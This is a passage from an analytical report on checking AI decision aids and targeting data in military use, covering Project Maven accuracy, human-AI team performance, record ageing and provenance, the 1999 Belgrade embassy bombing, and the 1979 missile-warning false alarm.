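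These numbers describe the learned models that recognise objects. CSIS distinguishes them from the Maven Smart System, so the 60% is not a score for the whole platform. The two summaries also omit how often the software or the analysts labelled a harmless object as a weapon. A buyer would need those rates to compare the consequences of errors, as in the example of the two aids. Speed also affects how many tanks are found. An analyst with time for 10 images, each showing a tank, will find about eight tanks at 84%, while software that gets through 100 such images will find about 60.

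The figures describe earlier versions of the models, which engineers have kept retraining. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, described some of this work in an interview, Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. She said that in early 2022 the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, so US staff gathered new satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight. She also said that automatic target recognition on board drones had not been successful, although the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

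Newer official claims are mostly about speed and volume:

- In May 2025 Breaking Defense (2025) quoted NGA's director as saying that one targeting cell had cut the time from detection to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise.
- Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted through 40% more imagery in a year.
- GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) puts the number of targets that Maven can process at 5,000 a day, up from about 1,000 before it included language models.

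NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims that Maven can tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", and Pierson writes that analysts treat automation as merely advisory even when models outperform people working alone. Neither gives a supporting figure comparable to the 60% and 84%. According to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026), NGA runs a 90-day process to accredit commercial image-recognition models. That process should produce the accuracy figures that outsiders lack.

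Even a high recognition score would not show that the resulting decisions were good. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, describes a US raid in Syria in October 2019. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, a farm worker named Barakat, said that he and two friends had been driving home from an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the detection would still count as correct in a test of object recognition, because there was a vehicle.

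Shabibi also compared harm to civilians in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. He found that harm had increased, with no evidence that Maven had reduced it. This is evidence against claims that the software made strikes safer, but it cannot show that the software caused the increase, because the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified and the comparison also reflects every other change in the campaign.

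### Do people and AI do better together?

Armed forces seldom intend an aid to work alone, so the result that matters most to them is how well people perform with it. The largest body of evidence comes from civilian experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

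They expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This shortfall was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) in tasks that required choosing between fixed options, as most military uses of an aid do.

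The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
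| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

To explain this, they hypothesize that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

Campagner and colleagues set out a method in which testers record, for each case, whether the person's own judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were right. Provided that people keep any answer on which they and the AI agree, the combination beats the AI only if people correct wrong advice in more cases than they reject right advice. Corrections outnumbered wrongful rejections by 17 in every 100 bird photographs, but wrongful rejections outnumbered corrections by four in every 100 hotel reviews.

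In seven medical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which a much stronger algorithm leads people to stop correcting it, so the combination does no better than the algorithm alone. They also found that even when people showed some automation bias, the combination could outperform both the people and the algorithm, as long as the two tended to make different mistakes.

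Later work has mostly confirmed the 2024 pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results bear on the second comparison. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

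There are reasons to be cautious about applying this to a warship. *AutoAnalysis* excluded rule-based aids. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The standard of comparison is also severe, because researchers identify the better partner after seeing the scores, while a commander has to guess in advance which will be better in tomorrow's weather.

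Still, the pattern suggests that armed forces should treat strong and weak aids differently. On the 2024 figures, Maven recognised objects less well than the analysts did, and combining people with an aid tends to help when the aid is the weaker of the two. If the models have since become better than the analysts, as Pierson implies, an analyst who reviews every label may now be removing more right answers than wrong ones. Dividing the work between analysts and the aid may then produce better results than having a person review everything. Both analyses suggest this, though the 2024 one had only three experiments in which people and AI handled separate parts of a task, and the 2026 one found only a correlation.

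### Judging first

Once an aid is in service, the easiest second opinion to get is the user's own, provided the user forms it before seeing the aid's. For example, an analyst looks at an image, records "truck" or "launcher", and only then opens the aid's label. The unit can also use these records to keep comparing the analysts with the aid, once the correct answer for each case is known.

*To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants, tested designs that force people to think before they accept advice, including one that made them answer first. Together these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Because the main result combined several designs, it does not show how much of the benefit came from answering first.

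Asking people to make a first judgement before they see an aid's advice can lead them to reject correct advice. Campagner and colleagues call this self-anchoring, in which a person whose first answer is wrong keeps it despite right advice. First judgements also take time, and the amount depends on the number of targets. If Maven put forward 5,000 targets in a day and an analyst spent one minute on each before seeing the label, the work would take 83 hours, or about ten people on eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 100 people. GZERO Media reports Manson's account of an Army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared. Making a first judgement would have slowed him down, as intended, but a headquarters that measures success in targets per day is likely to drop this step.

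Doing the work themselves also gives analysts experience, a benefit that an hour-long experiment cannot measure. Military surveillance analysts interviewed by Bellotti's company pointed out that every senior analyst had learned the trade by doing the dull work at the level below. If software takes over that work, the next generation may lack the experience to form a first judgement worth recording.

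### A second analyst or a second system

A second analyst can give an independent opinion only if they do not know the first analyst's conclusion or the aid's. Someone who opens a file marked "barracks, confirmed" would have to contradict a colleague to disagree, and it is easier to say nothing. Blind review doubles the working time and takes some organisation, because the label has to stay hidden until the second answer is recorded. It can also lead a unit to reject correct advice if the second analyst is mistaken.

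Using a second system instead adds little delay once it is running. The errors it can catch depend on how it differs from the first. A learned model or a program with separately written rules may expose a faulty rule by giving different advice. Different software reading the same database will repeat any factual error in it, so two systems from different companies that share one target database provide much less protection than they appear to. For the ship with the faulty navigation system, the most useful check would be the same five rules running on another ship, because that ship would have its own position data.

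The same applies to people. An analyst and an aid that both work from a ten-year-old map will agree about a building that has since become a school.

### When the judges disagree

A second opinion is of little use unless the unit has decided beforehand how to use it. Campagner and colleagues describe two simple rules. Under the first, a case counts as positive only if both judges call it positive. Under the second, one positive judgement is enough.

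The earlier example of 1,000 aircraft illustrates the difference. The aid catches 9 of the 10 hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, while the operator catches 7 and wrongly suspects 10%. This comparison assumes that the operator has not seen the aid's answer and that the aid's mistakes are unrelated to the operator's.

| Call the aircraft hostile if | Hostile caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 | Cheapest rule if a miss is as bad as |
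|---|---|---|---|
| Both say so | 6.3 | 5 | fewer than about 17 false alarms |
| The aid says so | 9 | 50 | about 17 to 134 false alarms |
| Either says so | 9.7 | 144 | more than about 134 false alarms |

Requiring agreement removes about 45 of the aid's 50 false alarms, but also an average of 2.7 of its nine correct alarms. The best rule depends on how many aircraft are hostile as well as on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If 100 of the 1,000 aircraft were hostile, requiring agreement would be best only when a miss was less than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and acting on an alarm from either judge would be best when a miss was more than about 12 times as bad.

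A unit can also treat disagreement as a reason to check again. In this example the operator and the aid disagree about 142 aircraft in every 1,000, of which only three or four are hostile. A 30-second radio call to each of the 142 would take 71 minutes, spread over all 1,000 flights. If the calls always revealed the truth, which real ones do not, the crew would catch 9.7 of the 10 hostile aircraft with five false alarms. That is far better than any of the three fixed rules, and it is the strongest argument for a second opinion when there is time to follow it up.

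When there is no time to compare the aid's advice with another judgment, the unit needs a default. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute, and its default was to trust the system's label. A commander can set a different default for each threat, for example holding fire on an unconfirmed aircraft but not on an unconfirmed ballistic missile.

### Showing explanations and confidence

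Designers often hope that showing an aid's reasons will help users judge its advice, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI that gave explanations (*p* = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

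An average can also hide opposite effects. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. That helps when the advice is good but raises over-reliance when it is bad. An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it lets people find a mistake faster than they could by redoing the whole task. A rule trace is more likely to do this if it gives the source of each fact as well as the rules.

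Reading a short trace takes a few seconds, and reading a long one takes minutes. An officer may also reject sound advice because one line of the explanation looks odd, even if the conclusion does not depend on that line.

Confidence displays also had no significant effect on average in the 2024 analysis. A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate, meaning that about nine in ten of the recommendations marked 90% turn out to be right. Users also need to know what to do with the number, and Pierson writes that US forces have little doctrine on handling confidence scores.

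Ignoring every recommendation below a certainty cut-off can discard more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Suppose an aid marks 40 of its 100 recommendations as 65% certain, and the figure is accurate. An officer who discards all 40 avoids 14 mistakes but loses 26 correct recommendations. It would be better to use the figure to decide which recommendations to check first, which takes time but doesn't discard any of them.

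### Training with deliberate faults

People who have never seen an aid fail have little reason to look for failures, so trainers can deliberately include some in training. In a 2008 study by J. Elin Bahner and colleagues, participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still incompletely, than those who had only been told that it could fail. This fits Skitka's finding that a general instruction to verify made no significant difference.

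Software companies use a similar method on their own engineers. Bellotti describes how Google began deliberately triggering errors in its internal services, because design teams had assumed those services never failed and had built nothing to handle failures. In a military exercise, trainers could shift a ship's stored position by four miles or restore an old entry for a building, and see who notices. Faulty data tests a rule-based aid's users better than absurd recommendations do, because the trace will look perfect.

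Including false recommendations in training takes up exercise time but does not slow real decisions. However, a trainer who has only a day may make one recommendation in five false, when the real figure is one in 500. Crews who leave believing the training figure will reject good advice in service. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling crews the real rate afterwards and by including long stretches in which the aid is right.

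CSET recommends formal examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular recertification of their units. Planting faults in these examinations would let examiners measure the share of wrong recommendations that a crew catches and the share of correct ones that it rejects. Examiners would need both measures, because a crew that rejected every recommendation would pass on the first alone.

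## What makes a record accurate enough to act on

A record can mislead the people who use it in at least six ways. The examples here are invented.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| False when entered | An analyst takes a grain store for an ammunition store and files it as one |
| True once, now out of date | A barracks closed five years ago and a clinic has moved in |
| Right about the wrong place or person | A correct description of an enemy headquarters carries the coordinates of a block of flats |
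| Incomplete | The entry for a radar station omits the village school that shares its wall |
| Inconsistent with another record | One database lists an airfield as abandoned, while another lists 20 fighters there |
| Correct, but in a misleading category | An army hospital appears under "military installations" because the army owns it |

A reviewer can find an inconsistency without looking at the site, but it proves only that at least one of the two entries is wrong. The other five faults can go unnoticed in a database whose entries all agree.

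Misleading categories and missing details cause particular problems for a rule-based aid. A rule that proposes every military installation within 50 miles of the front as a target will include an army hospital categorized as a military installation, even though everything in the hospital's record is true. An aid that makes the closed-world assumption treats anything not recorded as false, so if a radar station's record omits the school beside it, the aid will proceed as though there were no school.

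### Why accuracy depends on the decision

A record can be accurate enough for a briefing but not for a strike. If it places a headquarters 300 metres from its true position, the error on a 1:1,000,000 briefing map is 0.3 millimetres, which nobody will notice. A guided bomb aimed at the same coordinates will hit someone else's building.

The type of target also matters. Hamre (1999), then US deputy secretary of defense, told Congress in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that a railway yard or an oil refinery is fairly easy to locate because its size and shape stand out in a picture, while an office building in a large city is much harder. He therefore thought the standard of proof for a location should be higher for offices than for refineries.

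A record can also give a building's position accurately to the metre but be wrong about what the building is used for. More precise weapons make this error worse because they reliably hit whatever stands at the coordinates.

An error rate that seems small for one decision can lead to several mistakes over a campaign. If 99% of entries are right, a planner who looks up a single site has a 1% chance of being misled, but a force that strikes 1,000 sites from the same list should expect about 10 mistakes.

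### The arithmetic of ageing

Suppose every entry in a database was correct when analysts made it, and 1% of sites change use each year. After one year, 99% of the entries are still correct. After two years, 99% of 99% are, or about 98%. After *n* years, the share that is wrong is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 6.8% for seven-year-old records.

The 1% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

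| Sites changing use each year | Wrong after 1 year | After 7 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 6.8% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 13.2% | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 30.2% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Target records can be many years old. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that US targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery before the strike in Minab. It also cites a former senior intelligence official who said that in the mid-2010s some target data for low-priority places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

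A single rate for all sites is a simplification. A dam will probably still be a dam in 20 years, while an office block may change tenants several times. War speeds up such changes, because troops leave their barracks and displaced families may move in. But many changes don't affect whether a site is a lawful target. A tank depot that becomes an artillery depot is still military. If only one change in four turned a military site into a civilian one, about 17 of the 68 wrong records would list a civilian site as military.

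An armed force could replace the assumption with an estimate by re-examining a random sample of records. If it checked 200 seven-year-old records and found that 14 sites had changed, the estimated rate of change would be about 1% a year. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.7%.

The risk from ageing records grows when an aid combines several of them. If a recommendation depends on five seven-year-old records that change independently, there is about a 30% chance that at least one is outdated, even if each has only a 1% chance of becoming outdated per year.

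Updating records is slow. According to the Los Angeles Times, US intelligence staff began in 2017 to revise several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, using new satellite images and other intelligence. They needed more than a year to update the critical information.

### Provenance

To know how old a record is, a user needs its provenance, meaning where it came from, when, and who has changed it. The date somebody saw the site matters more than the date somebody typed the entry. If an analyst copies a building's description from a 2010 map into a new database in 2024, the entry is two years old in 2026 but the observation behind it is 16. A program that accepts only entries from the past five years will still accept it.

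Provenance should also include the method used to obtain the data. An analyst may have read a position off a satellite image or estimated it from a street address, and the coordinates will look equally exact on the screen either way. When a source turns out to be bad, provenance lets staff find every other record that depends on it.

### How NATO grades sources and reports

Intelligence staff also need to record how far they believe a report. NATO's system, often called the Admiralty Code, uses a letter for the source and a number for the report:

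| Source | Report |
|---|---|
| A: reliable | 1: confirmed by independent sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth cannot be judged |

A report needs separate grades for its source and its content because an honest source can be mistaken and a liar can tell the truth. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* (pangearesearch) gives the example of a report graded B2. The B means that the source has a strong record, and the 2 means that the content fits other reporting but nobody has independently confirmed it.

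One common complaint is about the wording of the grades. The encyclopedia entry *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces the definitions in a US Army field manual. Sources graded C and D have both "provided valid information in the past". The only difference is that an analyst has "doubts" about a C source and "significant doubts" about a D source. The definitions give no numbers to separate these levels of doubt, so two careful analysts can give the same source different grades.

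Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study how intelligence staff evaluate information, argued in 2019 that rating a source with a single letter also obscures how its reliability varies by subject. A dock worker may be an excellent source on which ships are in port but a poor one on the navy's plans.

In practice, people may not keep the two judgements separate. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in a 1968 study for the US Army that most reports received matching grades, such as B2 or C3. Good sources do tend to give true reports, so the matches don't prove carelessness. But if the number usually follows from the letter, it adds little information.

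The scale also causes trouble for software because F and 6 come last in their columns but mean "unknown". A rule that accepts sources graded A to C and rejects the rest would treat a new source, who may be excellent, like a known liar. A grade also describes a report only as of the day the analyst assessed it. A true report from 2015 that soldiers were living in a barracks may still be graded A1 after they have left.

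### When one source looks like several

The top grade for a report requires independent sources. Counting documents is not enough to show that sources are independent because of circular reporting, in which information from one source arrives by different routes and appears to confirm itself.

For example, an informant tells an intelligence agency that a militia has its headquarters in a certain building. The agency passes the report to an ally, leaving out the informant's name for safety. The ally repeats the claim in its own summary and sends that summary back to the agency. A newspaper then quotes an official who has read the summary. An analyst who searches for the building now finds three documents from three organisations, all based on the informant's claim.

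Counting copies of one report as separate evidence can greatly distort a calculation. Suppose the analyst initially thought there was a 20% chance that the building was the headquarters, and that each report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to 50%. Three independent reports would raise it to 94%, but three copies of one report should leave it at 50%. An aid that counts the copies separately will therefore give 94% instead of 50%.

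Agencies have good reasons to hide their sources, but doing so makes the fault hard to find. Databases can have the same fault without any informant, if the people who build one database copy entries from another.

### The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US B-2 bomber dropped five guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The crew believed they were attacking the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that handled military purchases.

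US officials explained the mistake in unusual detail, but China did not accept their explanation. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), which Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering presented to the Chinese government in June 1999, gives the fullest account of how the mistake began. CIA director George Tenet testified to Congress the following month (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, CIA, 1999), and Hamre spoke at the same hearing. All three represented the government that had dropped the bombs, and Pickering spoke before investigators had finished their interviews.

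According to this account, the CIA had the directorate's correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2. Intelligence officials said three days after the strike, in the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999), that multiple sources had supplied it. The address might have earned a high grade on NATO's scale, but the problem arose in converting it to coordinates.

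An intelligence officer in Washington tried to locate the directorate using three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, none of which showed it. On the 1997 map, the officer marked three buildings with known addresses about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti: two hotels and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party. The officer then drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti and applied the same house numbers there.

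The officer's technique assumed that parallel streets in New Belgrade had matching numbers, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. Several of the assumptions were wrong. Soldiers learn the technique to find the approximate position of a distant object, and it is unsuitable for aiming a bomb. It led the officer to the embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

The CIA reviewed the proposed target at three meetings, and Tenet said that nobody explained or questioned the method used to locate it. The location "took on the mantle of fact". The papers sent to the military included no warning about the location, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate.

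### What the databases contained

Staff then ran the coordinates through several intelligence and military databases to look for embassies, hospitals, schools and places of worship nearby. The embassy had moved in 1996. Every database that included it still had the old address, about four miles away, so the search found no protected site.

The agreement among the databases was very weak evidence that they were accurate. Pickering explained that the list of targets and the list of places not to hit "were not independently constructed", so the same outdated entry appeared in both and checking one against the other could not expose it.

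The correct address was in the phone book, and US officials had visited the building. At the May briefing, the intelligence officials said that databases go out of date either because nobody sends in a report or because nobody enters it quickly enough, and that they had not found any report of the move. By June investigators had found a 1997 report that gave the new address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Tenet said that the databases existed to catalogue targets, and that embassies received little attention because they were not targets.

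### Why the review missed it

European Command's review compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (the forerunner of NGA) had entered in the database. Tenet and Pickering both called this circular. A match could show that the two entries agreed, but not that either gave the directorate's actual location.

Other reviewers concentrated on the target's military value, the best way to attack it and the risk to people nearby. They examined satellite images and saw no flags or seals. Intelligence officials later said the building had looked much like the headquarters they expected. Hamre testified that senior officers did not normally question a target's location when approving it, but would have questioned this one if the file had described how the analyst found it.

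One intelligence officer had doubts. He had come across the proposal by chance and remembered reading that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his doubts, but he left for a training course without passing it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's target list. By the time he reached another officer in Naples, the bomber was on its way. People in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building belonged to the directorate but might not be its headquarters.

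The CIA did not usually propose specific buildings as targets and had no written procedure for doing so. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999), this was the only target the agency chose in the campaign. That makes the case unusual, but the reviewers who missed the error were part of the ordinary review system.

Hamre told Congress that the embassy error was the only case among more than 900 targets in which staff had placed the target in the wrong building, and that the system had worked for 99.9% of them. That count of errors is probably a minimum. His testimony also listed 30 incidents of unintended damage, 14 of which investigators had not yet explained. The embassy error was also impossible to overlook, whereas if the same method had led to an ordinary office block, perhaps nobody would have reported a mistake.

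This also limits what better embassy records could have achieved. Tenet and Pickering were right that a correct entry would have exposed the error in this case. But it would not have shown where the directorate was, and embassy records would not have helped if the building mistaken for the directorate had belonged to a business, such as an insurance company, rather than an embassy.

People chose the target using maps and databases, and none of the testimony describes a decision aid that recommended it. But the search for protected sites worked like a rule in such an aid, and both positions it relied on, the directorate's and the embassy's, were wrong.

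### The Modernized Integrated Database

Tenet told Congress that agencies routinely gave database maintenance a low priority and often cut it first when resources were tight. The main US database for this kind of information is still the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and was already in use when he spoke. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs it.

The Los Angeles Times reports that US targeting doctrine, in a non-public version revised in April 2026, makes MIDB the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists. MIDB is also a baseline source on installations, military forces and population centres. It stores records and does not itself recommend attacks, but hundreds of other intelligence and planning systems connect to it, so a false entry can reach many users who have never opened the database.

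The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined the plans to replace it. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) divides the organisations involved into three groups, some of which overlap:

- Producers create and update the official records. They include defence intelligence agencies, the armed services' intelligence centres and the regional combatant commands.
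- Contributors, such as NGA and the National Security Agency, supply the information behind the records.
- Consumers use the records, often through another system.

Only certain organisations may change MIDB's records in each subject area. This limits who can introduce an error, but it also means someone who notices one may not be authorised to correct it.

GAO found that MIDB could no longer meet demand. It relied heavily on manual updates, could not store everything users needed, and did not cover areas such as space and cyberspace. These findings explain why errors would be hard to keep out, but the auditors did not measure how many records were wrong, so there is no error rate from their work for the ageing calculation.

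### MARS, its delayed successor

DIA began developing the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS) in 2018. The agency planned five modules, covering infrastructure, the organisation and equipment of foreign forces, data for military missions, cyberspace, and space. MARS would take in far more data than MIDB, including publicly available information, and would use automation to process it. It would also track forces as they moved.

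Some of these improvements carry risks for accuracy. DIA intended to let anyone in the defence intelligence community add or update records. Whoever noticed a mistake could then correct it, but more people could also introduce mistakes, and GAO wrote that it was unclear how DIA would check and validate the entries in good time. DIA might also struggle to validate the algorithms in a way that analysts could understand, because the technology for doing so was immature.

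Users were unsure how DIA was using their comments, so GAO made a single recommendation, that DIA produce a detailed plan for involving them. GAO closed the recommendation after DIA issued the plan in June 2021, but the closure does not show whether MARS's records are accurate.

ExecutiveGov reported that Scott Berrier, then DIA's director, expected MARS to be fully operational in 2025. By October 2024 the date had slipped to 2026, according to *DIA Nearly Ready to Run AI-Enabled Intel Repository on SIPRNet* (Smith, 2024), which also reported that MARS would soon have permission to run on the Pentagon's classified network. Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* narrowed the date to early 2026 and said that DIA would retire MIDB afterwards.

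The Los Angeles Times reported that in June 2026 both systems were in use and the full transition was years behind schedule. Official targeting data still relied on MIDB. At least two other systems in which analysts entered remarks about imagery had historically not been connected to MIDB, and the resulting coordination problem continued. An analyst had entered a remark about the school in Minab into a tool of this kind.

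Errors in the old MIDB entries will carry over to MARS unless someone checks the records during the move. Berrier said that the new system "takes everything that's in MIDB" and adds modern tools. Without that check, a barracks that closed in 2015 will still be listed as a barracks in MARS, possibly with a newer date.

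## How to check the data behind a recommendation

An officer who receives a recommendation may be the last person with a chance to notice that a record behind it is wrong. One recommendation can draw on dozens of records, so the officer has to find the few that matter. Data validation means testing whether a data item is true and current enough for the decision it will support. A reviewer can do it in this order:

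1. Read the rule trace and pick out the facts that carry the conclusion.
2. For each fact, find out where it came from, when somebody observed it and when anybody last confirmed it.
3. Change each fact in turn, run the rules again and see whether the recommendation changes.
4. Get fresh information on the facts that matter.
5. Look for a source that does not draw on the same record.
6. Search for evidence that would rule the conclusion out.

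Steps 1 to 3 are quick and need only the aid and its records. They show where to focus the other steps, which may take hours. If a learned model supplied one of the facts, step 2 has to cover the model too. Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to ask how the model's developers collected the training data, how often they update it and what irregularities it might contain.

### A warehouse in a river port

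Suppose an aid recommends attacking a warehouse as an ammunition store. The case is invented, and the aid uses four rules:

- If the database lists a building as an ammunition store, it is a military store.
- If the army owns a building and the building has a guarded fence, it is a military store.
- If army lorries have visited a military store in the past 14 days, the store is active.
- If an active store is within 50 km of the front and has no protected site within 300 metres, recommend attacking it.

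The trace contains six facts, and the reviewer looks up the provenance of each.

| Fact | Source | Last observed |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition store | Target database, entry typed in 2024 from a 2016 survey | 2016 |
| Army owns it | The same survey | 2016 |
| Guarded fence | The same survey | 2016 |
| Army lorries present | A learned model's label on drone video | Three days ago |
| 31 km from the front | Current map | Yesterday |
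| No protected site within 300 metres | Search of the no-strike list | Unknown |

The reviewer then changes "ammunition store" to "no" and runs the rules again. The recommendation stays the same, because the rules still classify the building as a military store based on its ownership and fence. Changing only the ownership or only the fence makes no difference either. The three facts look unimportant when tested one at a time, but one bad survey could have gotten all of them wrong. When the reviewer changes all three together, the rules no longer produce the recommendation.

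A reviewer should therefore change facts from the same source together. The six facts here have 64 possible combinations of true and false, but they come from only four sources, so four changes are enough for a first check. The aid would also withdraw its recommendation if the lorries were absent or a protected site were nearby. The reviewer can check the distance later, because the map would have to be wrong by 19 km to affect the recommendation.

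Next, the reviewer asks for a new satellite image, which takes 50 minutes to arrive. It shows the fence but no guards. An analyst looks at the drone video again and agrees that the lorries are an army model. However, the army has sold hundreds of lorries of this model to hauliers, and the video does not show who owns the ones at the site.

A second intelligence database also lists the building as an ammunition store, but its entry cites the 2016 survey. The reviewer then finds the port authority's published list of tenants, according to which a food distributor has rented the warehouse since 2021. The port compiled the list from its own leases, so it did not copy the survey.

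The food business could still be a cover. The reviewer works out what would be expected at a food warehouse but hardly ever seen at an ammunition store, then looks for it in a month of earlier drone footage. The footage shows about 60 people queuing at the gate every Tuesday and leaving with sacks.

Bayes' theorem shows why this search was more useful than another look at the lorries. Suppose the reviewer first thought there was a 70% chance that the building held ammunition. If lorries of this model visit 80% of ammunition stores and 60% of food warehouses, seeing them raises the chance only to 76%. A search for more evidence of military use would probably have found more lorries. If civilians queue every week at 1% of ammunition stores and 50% of food warehouses, seeing the queue as well lowers the chance from 76% to 6%, even without the port's list.

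The reviewer sends the recommendation back with the reasons, reports the false entry to the people who are authorized to correct it, and asks which other records came from the 2016 survey. The review took two and a half hours: 10 minutes for the trace, the provenance and the changes, 50 minutes for the image, 30 minutes for the search for another source, and an hour for the old footage.

The food distribution was not in any of the aid's databases, so checking the six entries in the trace would not have revealed it.

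### Why the sources have to be independent

Suppose 1,000 false records go through two checks, each of which misses 10% of them. If the checks are independent, the second catches 90 of the 100 that the first missed, so 10 of the 1,000 (1%) get through. If both checks use the same database and miss an error whenever that database is wrong, they miss the same 100 records, so the second check catches nothing that the first missed.

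Most real cases fall between these two. If half of each check's misses come from a shared record, both checks miss the same 50 errors, so at least 5% of errors remain. They will also both miss two or three of the others by chance.

| Second check | Errors that get past both, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent, misses 10% | 10 |
| Independent, misses 30% | 30 |
| Independent, misses 50% | 50 |
| Misses 10%, half of them because of a shared record | about 53 |
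| Misses 10%, all of them because of a shared database | 100 |

An independent source that misses half of all errors is slightly better than an excellent one that shares half its misses with the first check. A third check that relied on the same record would still miss the 50 errors, so a phone call to somebody who knows the port may be more useful than another database.

A headquarters can measure how independent two data checks are by planting false records. If it plants 200 and each check misses 20, independent checks should miss only about two of the same records. If they miss 11 of the same records, they probably share a source. The test works only if the planted errors spread as real ones do, so a false entry has to appear in every database that would have copied it. Human reviewers also need to work without seeing each other's answers, as in the blind reviews described earlier.

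### The US false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Designers of the US missile-warning system gave it two independent kinds of sensor. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report on two senators' investigation for the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes how satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. A fire or a reflection that causes a false detection by a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one on radar.

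The sensors sent their data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. NORAD analysed the data and passed the results to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. Satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to these command posts, so their staff could compare NORAD's results with what those sensors had detected.

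On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers reported a large-scale Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles and leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, includes NORAD's later explanation to Hart that almost from the start its officers had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false.

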